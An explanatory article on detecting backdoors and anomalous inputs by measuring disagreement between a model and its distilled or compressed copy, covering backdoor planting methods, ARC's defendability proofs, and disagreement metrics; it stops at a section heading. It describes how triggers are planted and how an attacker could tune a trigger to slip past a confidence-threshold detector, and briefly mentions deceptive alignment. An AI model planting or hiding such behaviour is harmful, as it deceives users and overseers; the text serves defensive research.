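# Using disagreement between a model and its distilled or compressed copy to find backdoors and anomalous inputs

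## Why a model and its copy might disagree

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves normally without the trigger. One family of detection methods makes a second model (the comparison model) from the model under examination (the suspect model) and runs both on the same inputs. If the backdoor was not copied, the two models should give different answers on inputs that contain the trigger.

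People end up with suspect models because few train their own from scratch. Most pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts over 9,000 with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has edited them to stop refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these, and users can't easily tell whether the editor secretly added anything else.

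### What a backdoor looks like

Suppose a trainer wants a classifier to label any picture containing a small yellow sticker "truck". The trainer pastes the sticker onto some of the training pictures, relabels those pictures "truck", and trains the classifier as usual. The classifier then labels an ordinary picture of a cat correctly, but labels the same picture "truck" if the sticker is added. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated a version of this with traffic signs. A yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made the classifier label it a speed-limit sign, while accuracy on unmodified images fell by less than 1%.

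Their formal definition compares two models. On every input with the trigger, the backdoored model's top answer differs from that of the model an honest trainer would have delivered. Everything that follows builds on this comparison. However, the user never gets the honest model and has to build a stand-in for it, often from the suspect model itself.

Text backdoors work the same way. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks on language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) inserted the rare string "BadMagic" at random places in instructions and trained the chatbot Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse those instructions. The altered chatbot refused 94.5% of test instructions that contained the string and 2.5% of those that did not. The original chatbot refused fewer than 1% in either case.

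The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears, here 94.5%. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears anyway, here 2.5%. Both rates depend on what counts as the behavior. For refusal backdoors, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) counts an explicit refusal of an otherwise harmless request. An attacker also has to preserve clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right, or the owner will notice.

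Researchers can measure an attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this rate and has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that agrees with any wrong answer the user suggests when the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings.

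### Three ways to make the copy

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In backdoor work the teacher is usually the suspect. The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

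$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for class $i$, and $T$ is a setting called temperature, normally 1. If the logits for a photo of a BMW are 5 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot", the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1% at $T=1$, and 52%, 29% and 19% at $T=5$. The order of the wrong answers carries information, since a BMW looks more like a truck than like a carrot. A higher temperature raises the probabilities of the wrong answers enough for a student to learn from them.

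The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to lower the cross-entropy between the two:

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The training program averages $L$ over all the inputs in the distillation set. For the BMW at $T=5$, a student that assigns each class a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10. A student that matches the teacher exactly has a loss of 1.01, the lowest possible. The formula doesn't use correct labels, so a user can distill a suspect model with unlabeled pictures. If labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add a second term that uses them.

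Distillation can transfer much of a large network's accuracy to a smaller one. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities.

A language model predicts one token at a time, so logit distillation applies the same loss at every position in a text, with the whole vocabulary in place of the classes. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that lowering this loss is the same as lowering the Kullback–Leibler divergence from teacher to student, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In sequence distillation, the student trains on the teacher's responses as it would on human-written text, without the teacher's probabilities, so the method works even when the teacher's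 owner releases only text. In the on-policy variant, the student generates the response and the teacher guides it along the way, so the training also covers the student's own mistakes.

Feature matching needs the most access because it compares the two networks' internal features. In *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024), the loss is a distance $d(T_t(F_t), T_s(F_s))$, where $F_t$ and $F_s$ are the features that the teacher and student compute from the same input, and $T_t$ and $T_s$ transform those features before they are compared.

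Pruning and quantization, together called compression, shrink the suspect model directly instead of training another model to imitate it. Pruning sets the less important weights to zero. One setting that Li and colleagues tested does this to four of every eight weights. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight is rounded to the nearest one. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3.

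A compressed copy starts with the suspect model's weights, including any backdoor, and defenders hope that compression will damage the backdoor behavior. A distilled student can start from weights the attacker never touched, in which case it can only learn the backdoor during distillation.

### What the lessons leave out

A backdoored classifier behaves normally on ordinary images because they lack its trigger, such as a yellow sticker. Its predictions on those images reflect only what it learned about real categories like cats and trucks. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) uses this to clean up image classifiers, training a student on the suspect model's predictions for clean images. Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, had already proposed comparing such a student's predictions with those of the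 suspect model.

The student may not learn the backdoor, because the loss counts its mismatches with the teacher only on the distillation set. If two students give the same outputs on every picture in that set, they have the same loss, even if the sticker triggers the backdoor in only one of them. Training therefore doesn't directly favor the student with the backdoor. If the sticker had no effect on the student at the start, it will probably still have none after training.

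In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled a backdoored Llama 2 chatbot into a clean one. The teacher had a rare-word trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. It complied with about 70 of 300 requests when the trigger was present and 8 when it was absent. For distillation they used Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions in which trigger words hardly ever occur. The student complied with 2 requests when the trigger was present and 9 when it was absent, so the trigger did not increase its compliance. They also built other triggers that do pass to students.

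A backdoor will probably not transfer to the student if its trigger is missing from the distillation data, but this isn't certain, because students also learn about inputs they were never shown. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the distillation set of their digit classifier, and the student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for certain 2s and 8s. A rare string has much less in common with ordinary prompts than a 3 has with an 8, which is presumably why a backdoor triggered by one transfers less well. A backdoor triggered by more common material might transfer better.

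The student can miss the backdoor because it is trained only on ordinary inputs. *DHBE* (2023), another method for erasing backdoors, instead trains the student on artificial images from a generator that searches for inputs on which teacher and student differ most. This pushes the student to match the teacher over the entire input space, so without an extra restraint it learns the backdoor as well. A perfect copy, the usual goal of distillation, would agree with the suspect model everywhere, so comparing the two would reveal nothing.

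### Four outcomes on a triggered input

Here, a model "fires" when it shows the planted behavior. When an input contains the trigger, the suspect model and its copy might both fire, only one might, or neither might.

| Suspect | Copy | Do they disagree? | How it can come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Does not fire | Yes | The copying left the backdoor behind |
| Does not fire | Fires | Yes | The backdoor entered during copying, or compression woke it |
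| Fires | Fires | No | The copy inherited the backdoor |
| Does not fire | Does not fire | No | The trigger failed on this input |

The methods are designed to catch a backdoored model whose copy is clean, but the reverse can also happen. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma (2025) deliberately produced a backdoored student from a clean teacher. Ma added images to the distillation set that carried a trigger and had been separately manipulated so that the teacher assigned them to the attacker's chosen class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class, while the teacher stayed clean. A compression-conditioned backdoor, which is inactive in the original model and becomes active once someone prunes or quantizes it, produces the same pattern. A user therefore can't tell from a disagreement alone which model is at fault.

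Agreement is harder to interpret. Both models show the backdoor behavior when the backdoor has survived the copying, which according to *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) requires that the trigger occur naturally in the clean distillation data. Both can also behave normally on a triggered input. De Muri and colleagues' teacher showed the backdoor behavior on only 70 of 300 triggered requests, so even a comparison model without the backdoor would have matched it on most of the other 230.

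The two models' top answers will visibly disagree only if the planted answer differs from the normal one, a condition the table does not show. If the sticker is on a picture of an actual truck, the backdoor makes the suspect answer "truck", and the copy also answers "truck" because it recognizes the object. The same happens when a refusal trigger appears in a request that any well-behaved chatbot would refuse.

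### Is the input bad, is the model bad, is the copy safe?

People use disagreement to answer three questions, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the multi-year US intelligence research program TrojAI, distinguishes detecting a trojaned model from mitigating the harm it can do. It counts both rejecting suspicious inputs and correcting or replacing the model as mitigation. Rejecting an input leaves the backdoor in the model, while correcting the model is meant to remove it.

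**Is this input bad?** The user has one input and wants to know whether to trust the suspect model's answer to it. The detector scores each input, for instance by the size of the disagreement, and flags everything above a threshold. *ConfGuard* (2025), a detector for language models, reports its true positive rate (the share of backdoor inputs it catches) and false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags).

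Suppose three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four good ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 catches two of the three bad inputs and flags no good ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one of the four good inputs.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector separates bad inputs from good ones without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad input scores higher than a random good one. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of a bad and a good input. The bad input scores higher in all but one pair, where it scores 0.4 and the good input scores 0.5, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

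A backdoor is only one possible cause of a high disagreement score. The two models can also disagree on an anomalous input, one unlike anything in their training data, or on an ordinary input that the student never learned to handle.

**Is this model bad?** Here the detector classifies models, and AUROC measures how well it separates trojaned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues' test team built 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with trojans. A model can have a backdoor even if none of its inputs so far contained the trigger, so a month of perfect agreement with its copy is weak evidence that it is clean. False alarms were also a major problem throughout TrojAI, and they often turned out to be ordinary misclassifications by clean models.

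You can judge whether a copy is safe to use in place of a suspect model without deciding whether the suspect has a backdoor. The copy's safety and usefulness depend on how much of the planted behavior remains and how much ordinary ability was lost in copying. TrojAI combined the two in a score called fidelity, which is the relative drop in attack success rate multiplied by the share of accuracy retained. If a replacement lowers attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. A copy that can't do anything has an attack success rate of zero, but its fidelity is also zero because it retains no accuracy.

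But only someone who knows the trigger can compute that number. A user who replaces a downloaded model with a student can check the student's accuracy but has to trust that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues concluded that even after mitigation, a defender cannot be certain that a model is clean.

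## When disagreement can be guaranteed and when it cannot

A defender who can't be sure a model is clean may still be able to check each input as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, proved that such a check succeeds almost every time for some kinds of model, while for others no fast check does much better than random guessing. Their main method is to train a student on the suspect model's answers and see whether the two disagree on the input being checked. They chose to check inputs because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the model alone will reveal.

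### The game

Think of the model as a spam filter that labels every email 0 or 1. It belongs to some class of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks an original filter $f$ from the class and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary emails.
2. Chance draws one email $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$. This is the trigger.
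3. The attacker picks a backdoored filter $f^*$ from the class. It must mislabel the trigger but differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary emails:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random email or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

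The defender sees the filter's complete description and can run it on random ordinary emails, but has no clean copy to compare it with. Guessing wins half the time. The class is "$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$" if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The random draw in step 2 makes defense possible. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post from the authors' institute, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two filters that agree on most emails and use an email on which they disagree. Either filter could be the original, so the defender would have no way to tell which one was backdoored. For a similar reason, the attacker has to commit to $f$ before the draw. Otherwise, the attacker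 could wait to see $x^*$, then choose an $f$ with an oddity there and an $f^*$ without it.

### Train a copy and compare

Suppose the defender labels 10,000 random emails with the suspect filter, trains a student on them, and flags the email in question if the student and the filter disagree about it. Suppose also that the attacker altered one email in a million, and that a student trained on 10,000 of the original filter's labels is wrong on 1% of emails.

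If the email is the trigger, the student can fail to give the original answer for two reasons. The first is that an altered email got into its training set, which has a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The second is an ordinary mistake. When the training set contains no altered email, its labels are the same as the original filter's, so the defender gets the same student as the original filter would have produced. The trigger was chosen at random, independently of that student, so the student has a 1% chance of misclassifying it, as with any random email.

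Together these failures have a probability of at most about 2%. The student therefore gives the original answer at least about 98% of the time. The backdoored filter gives the opposite answer, so the two disagree and the defender detects the trigger. If the filter has no backdoor, the two disagree only when the student errs, so about 1% of ordinary emails cause false alarms.

A larger training set makes the student more accurate but is more likely to include an altered email. With a million emails, that probability is 63%. Christiano and colleagues therefore train many students on separate, moderately sized samples and take a majority vote. With 200,000 emails each, about 18% of the students are trained on an altered email, and the rest can outvote them. Their proof uses 922 students if the defender wants to be wrong at most 1% of the time. ARC calls the procedure "distillation plus ensembling".

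This argument works for any class that is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable, so every such class is also efficiently defendable when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any chosen accuracy from random labeled examples, whatever distribution they come from. The algorithm's running time must grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

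The converse is false, because a defender can win even on a class of functions that no fast algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues construct such a class from random-looking functions. Any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an $f^*$ close to $f$, and the defender wins by never raising an alarm.

### How rare the altered inputs have to be

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, $d$, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each filter in a class marks an email as spam if its number of links is above some cutoff. These filters can label a single email either way, but no cutoff marks an email with two links as spam and one with five links as safe, so $d = 1$. More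 flexible classes have a higher $d$ and need more examples to learn.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy wins with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ and at most about $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$, and never less than one half. With $d = 1{,}000$ and one altered input in a million, the probability of winning is between 98.5% and 99.95%. With one altered input in a thousand, even the best defender can barely do better than guessing. In that case, the attacker chooses ordinary inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and flips the label of one. The other labels don't help the defender detect the flip, because the class contains functions that match them with either label on that input.

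For neural networks, ARC puts the VC dimension close to the number of parameters. A network with 7 billion parameters would then have a guarantee better than guessing only if the attacker changed its output on fewer than about one in 210 billion ordinary inputs. ARC concedes that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Because the defense uses learning, it should work better than the bound predicts if networks also learn better than the bound predicts.

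A defender can also get a second model without retraining. Christiano and colleagues analyze a defender who picks a function at random from the neighborhood of the suspect model, favoring functions that agree with it on more inputs. The guarantee is nearly as strong as the one for retraining, and they suggest approximating the draw by adding random noise to the suspect model's weights. Pruning and quantization also produce a near neighbor, but they don't choose it at random, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

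### Decision trees need no copy

A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random bits, one input in $2^k$ reaches a given leaf at depth $k$. A backdoor that affects very few inputs therefore has to be deep in the tree, so the defender can check how deep each input goes.

If trees have at most 1,000 leaves, a defender can flag every input that needs 17 or more questions. Each leaf at that depth receives at most one input in 131,072, so false alarms affect less than 1% of inputs. Suppose the original tree answers the trigger within 16 questions. If the backdoored tree did too, the two trees would check at most 32 bits between them, and they would disagree on every input that matches the trigger on those bits, which is at least one input in 4.3 billion. If the attacker may alter only one in 10 billion, the backdoored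 tree must use more than 16 questions on the trigger, so the defender flags it.

The check takes as long as running the tree once. Any learning algorithm would be slower, so here defense is easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues call a defense "mechanistic" if it is based on how the model arrives at an answer, and they would like one for neural networks. But such a defense is difficult even for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that differs from a much simpler one on a single input, although on random inputs each of its gates receives every possible pattern at least one time in eight. A defender looking for unusual patterns at the gates would miss that input.

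Progress on neural networks has been slow. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the broader goal of noticing when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. A researcher at ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned this goal into a precise mathematical conjecture. Work on it had mostly been set aside.

### Obfuscated programs

Boolean circuits are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defense exists for circuits of polynomial size. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on an indistinguishability obfuscator, which rewrites a program without changing its behavior. If two programs behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell which of them a rewritten version came from.

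The attacker's original function $f$ is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, whose outputs look like coin flips to anyone without its secret key. After $x^*$ is drawn, the attacker "punctures" the key at $x^*$. The punctured key still computes the function everywhere else but gives no usable information about its value at $x^*$. The backdoored program uses this key, stores the wrong answer for $x^*$, and is also obfuscated.

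The defender can't tell $f$ from the backdoored program $f^*$, as a comparison with a third program shows. The third program uses the punctured key but stores the *right* answer. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the obfuscator hides the difference between them. It differs from $f^*$ only in the stored answer, and nobody with just the punctured key can tell the right answer from the wrong one. The defender therefore wins barely more than half the time.

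Copying fails here because a student can't learn to predict outputs that look like coin flips. It disagrees with the suspect model on about half of all inputs, whether or not anyone planted a backdoor. The defender would notice the failure but would have no better method.

Nobody is likely to upload such a model soon. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes current obfuscators as inefficient and far from practical. Christiano and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to produce such a model. They do think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people already struggle to reverse engineer networks. They leave open whether shallow circuits are defendable.

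A defender with the original key could compute the right answer and easily catch the trigger. ARC's plan for AI developers follows similar reasoning. Developers would watch the training process and record structure as it enters the weights, because analyzing finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. Someone who downloads a finished model can't watch its training.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that the obfuscation problem disappears if the attacker can only insert the backdoor by poisoning the labels of training examples. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails.

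Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fires if the number at one secret position is at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85–93% accuracy. Under a hard rule, the backdoor fires if the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Both sides' models scored 48–51% on this rule, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples without learning the rule.

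This helps a defender who has examples of the trigger, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has none. Kaneko also tried getting the examples from Piccolo, an existing method for finding triggers. This worked when the trigger was a few strings that all had to appear, but with ten strings, most runs fell short of 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, which anyone who uploads a modified model could do.

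### Real triggers and real networks

Real attackers pick a trigger like "BadMagic" because it almost never occurs in ordinary inputs, rather than drawing one from those inputs at random. This helps with one half of the earlier arithmetic, since 10,000 ordinary prompts will contain no triggers. But the student's 1% error rate is an average over ordinary prompts, and on prompts containing strange strings it could be 1% or 40%. In De Muri and colleagues' experiment, the student did ignore its teacher's rare-word trigger, but the theorem doesn't predict that result. Activation-matched finetuning, a related practical defense for language models, has no such guarantee either.

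An attacker who chooses the trigger can also exploit the student's mistakes. If students tend to mistake a certain kind of van for a truck, the attacker can plant the answer "truck" for a picture of such a van, and the student will agree with the suspect model.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, make the opposite assumption, that the attacker picks the input but not the task. They remove backdoors without detecting them. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 35 modulo 100, the user picks a random number, such as 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 and 35 − 47. It returns 67 and 88, and the user has it add those to get 55. Each query is random, so an error planted at "20 + 35" doesn't matter. All three answers are right more than half the time, so repeating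 this and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time.

The method requires a task whose known structure lets the user rebuild one answer from others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of it work for tasks close to linear functions, polynomials and some simple Boolean functions. Nobody knows of such a structure for recognizing trucks or answering questions.

Christiano and colleagues had a different application in mind, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. Deceptive alignment involves no attacker, and nobody draws the trigger at random. ARC doubts that copying would help, because the newly trained model could have the same problem.

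The lack of a learning guarantee for large networks matters less in practice, because a user can measure how often the student disagrees with the suspect on fresh ordinary inputs. If they disagree on 10% of those inputs, the user should expect about 10% false alarms, and the earlier argument still guarantees that the test catches about 89% of randomly drawn triggers. But half of all cases in the game are triggers, while in real use triggers may be extremely rare. If one email in a million is a trigger, even a student with 1% false alarms flags about 10,000 harmless emails for every trigger it catches.

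## Choosing a comparison model, a measure and a threshold

How many harmless inputs a detector flags depends first on the comparison model. The main candidates differ in what a user needs to make them and in what they should leave behind:

| Comparison model | Access and data needed | What it should lack |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled student | The suspect's answers on unlabeled ordinary inputs | Behavior that those inputs never set off |
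| Clean fine-tuned copy | The suspect's weights and a trusted training set | Behavior that further training overwrites |
| Pruned or quantized copy | The suspect's weights and little or no data | Behavior that depends on small or exact weight values |
| Public base model | The original release and no data | Everything added since that release |
| Student trained without the teacher | Trusted labeled data and no access to the suspect | Everything specific to the suspect |

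The public base model can serve as the comparison model only when the suspect is a modified version of a known release, like the "abliterated" chatbots on Hugging Face. The base model can't contain anything the uploader added, but it also lacks the changes the uploader advertised, so the two models will disagree on every request that the base model refuses and the suspect answers.

A student trained without the teacher cannot inherit its backdoor, but it disagrees with the teacher more on ordinary inputs. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares distilled students with the same networks trained without a teacher to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, and on average it cut the divergence between them by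 more than half.

A copy that closely matches the suspect model causes few false alarms but is more likely to keep the backdoor. A less similar model probably lacks the backdoor but also disagrees with the suspect model on many harmless inputs.

### Four measures of disagreement

A gap in accuracy is a poor measure of disagreement because changes for the better and for the worse cancel out. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed list, and a 4-bit copy of it. On 31,275 questions, the copy got only six fewer right, but 1,000 of its answers differed from the original's: 436 changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

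Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues had already found this pattern in quantized chatbots in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original's while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Their "flips" metric leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would have raised the count by 20–40%. The flip rate defined here counts every change of top answer, so a user can measure it on any collection of inputs, even one without correct labels.

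Let $p_i$ be the probability that the suspect gives to answer $i$, and $q_i$ the probability that the comparison model gives to it. Over $N$ inputs, the **flip rate** is the share on which the top answers differ:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_i p_i(x) \neq \arg\max_i q_i(x)\right]$$

**Total variation** (TV) is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one model's distribution into the other's:

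$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

**KL divergence** compares the probabilities as ratios and weights each ratio by the suspect's own probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

**Activation distance**, or the residual, compares the numbers inside the two networks. If $a_S$ and $a_C$ are the activations of the suspect and the comparison model at a matching layer, it is

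$$r = \lVert a_S - a_C \rVert_2$$

For example, activations of (2, 0, 1) and (2, 3, 5) are a distance of 5 apart. The measure requires access to both networks, and their layers must match in size or be transformed until they do. The name "activation distance" can mislead, because *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) uses it for a distance between output probabilities.

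A larger divergence on one input than on another doesn't imply that the models' top answers differ. Suppose the suspect model gives a photo probabilities of 50% for "car", 40% for "truck" and 10% for "carrot", and the comparison model gives 40%, 50% and 10%. Their top answers differ, the TV is 0.10 and the KL is 0.022 nats. On a second photo, the suspect model gives 90%, 8% and 2%, and the comparison model gives 80%, 18% and 2%. The TV is again 0.10 and the KL is higher, at 0.041 nats, but both models answer "car".

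Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, prefer TV to KL because TV is easier to interpret. The quantity 1 − TV is the share of probability that the two distributions have in common, so a TV of 0.10 means 90% overlap. KL has no upper limit, and swapping the two models changes its value, from 0.041 to 0.052 for the second photo. If the suspect gives "truck" a probability of 50% and the comparison model gives it one in a million, that answer alone adds 6.6 nats to KL. This makes KL sensitive to a planted answer that the comparison model gives almost no probability, but also to harmless differences between tiny probabilities.

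### How many decisions a given divergence changes

Published comparisons often report only an average KL, but you can tell little from that about how many decisions changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how the two are related in 802 copies of 19 open language models, altered in nine ways that included rounding weights, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio gave each original and its copy the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. If each model had generated its own text, one early difference could have made everything after it differ too.

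The flip rate was close to the average TV. The median ratio of flip rate to average TV was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. An average TV of 0.04 therefore typically means about 4.2% of decisions changed.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is near one. Suppose only two tokens have any probability, and the gap between them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percentage points. Compression moves 4 points from one token to the other, so the TV is 0.04 and the gap changes by 8 points. Half of these shifts favor the less likely token, and they flip the 8% of decisions in which the gap was under 8 points. Overall, 4% of decisions flip. In real text, gaps are not evenly spread, which adds flips, and tokens outside the top two absorb some of the shift, which removes flips. Felicio found that these effects largely cancel.

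KL grows with the square of a small shift. If the original gives two tokens 50% each, moving 1 point between them produces a KL of 0.0002, and moving 2 points produces 0.0008. The shift doubles while KL quadruples. Flips grow roughly in proportion to the shift, so they follow the square root of KL:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. A KL of 0.04 nats, whose square root is 0.2, can therefore mean that about 3% of decisions changed (0.130 × 0.2) or about 11% did (0.565 × 0.2).

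Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over tokens before anyone takes the square root. If ten tokens each have a KL of 0.04, the average KL is 0.04 and the average square root is 0.2. If one token has a KL of 0.4 and the other nine have none, the average KL is still 0.04, but the average square root is only 0.063, so one would expect about a third as many flips. Ordinary Wikipedia text is closer to the first case, while math word problems resemble the second, because most of their tokens are almost certain and a few account for the divergence.

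Felicio also checked how often each measure ranks two copies in the wrong order. Among pairs from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, KL was smaller for the copy with more changed decisions 10.8% of the time, and TV was smaller 1.3% of the time. Within one model and one text, KL misranked only 0.2% of pairs. A user who compares several copies of one suspect model on the same inputs can therefore rank them by KL, but shouldn't reuse a KL threshold from another experiment.

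The near-equality of TV and flips is an observed pattern that doesn't always hold. It held for eight models on a new collection of computer code, but in a further test one new model's ratio of flips to TV fell to 0.91 on code. Felicio did not test distilled or fine-tuned copies. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) found a much larger failure in Laya, a 421-million-parameter classifier. Rounding its weights gave a median ratio of 0.92 on familiar inputs, but deleting layers gave 0.07, because deletion flattened the probabilities while mostly leaving the top answer unchanged. When both models can be run, it is better to count flips directly, which takes no more compute than measuring a divergence.

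Felicio proved that, for any two models, the top answer can change only if the TV on that input is at least half of the original's lead over the runner-up. A confident planted answer that the comparison model doesn't share will therefore always get a high TV score. For example, if the suspect gives a planted answer 95% and the runner-up 3%, any comparison model with a different top answer has a TV of at least 0.46.

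### The noise floor

The noise floor is the background rate of harmless disagreement, and some of it appears even when both models are the same file. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran two models on 2,400 questions before and after restarting the server, switching serving software, changing the batch size, or swapping a low-level computing routine. These changes altered 0 to 0.92% of decisions, while quantizing the models with the software held fixed altered 0.88% to 5.79%.

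Repeating a run only once can understate how much identical runs disagree. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started one 4-bit copy three times with the same settings, one pair of runs differed on 4 decisions and the other two pairs differed on 22 each. They recommend running both models on the same software and repeating each build more than once.

Much of this noise comes from rounding. Many language models run in bf16, a 16-bit number format so coarse that two tokens can get exactly the same score. Felicio found such ties for first place at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21% for some models and texts. A tiny numerical change can then decide which token ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size can change a model's output, even when the model always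 picks the most likely token. Running the model in 32-bit precision nearly eliminated the variation.

Harmless changes of answer occur mostly where the original model is unsure. Dutta and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot changed 5.0% of its correct answers and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, where the model's first choice tends to have a smaller lead over its second. In the 9-billion-parameter model that Blagojevich and Sunderland studied, the noisiest 4-bit copy changed 1,426 of 31,275 answers. Only 11 of those changes were on the 18,125 questions where the original was at least 90% confident.

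A detector could use this by flagging only disagreements where the suspect model is at least 90% confident. On that set of questions, it would have raised 11 false alarms instead of 1,426. But it would miss any trigger that produces the planted answer with lower confidence, and an attacker who knew the rule could try to design such a trigger.

### Students rarely match their teachers

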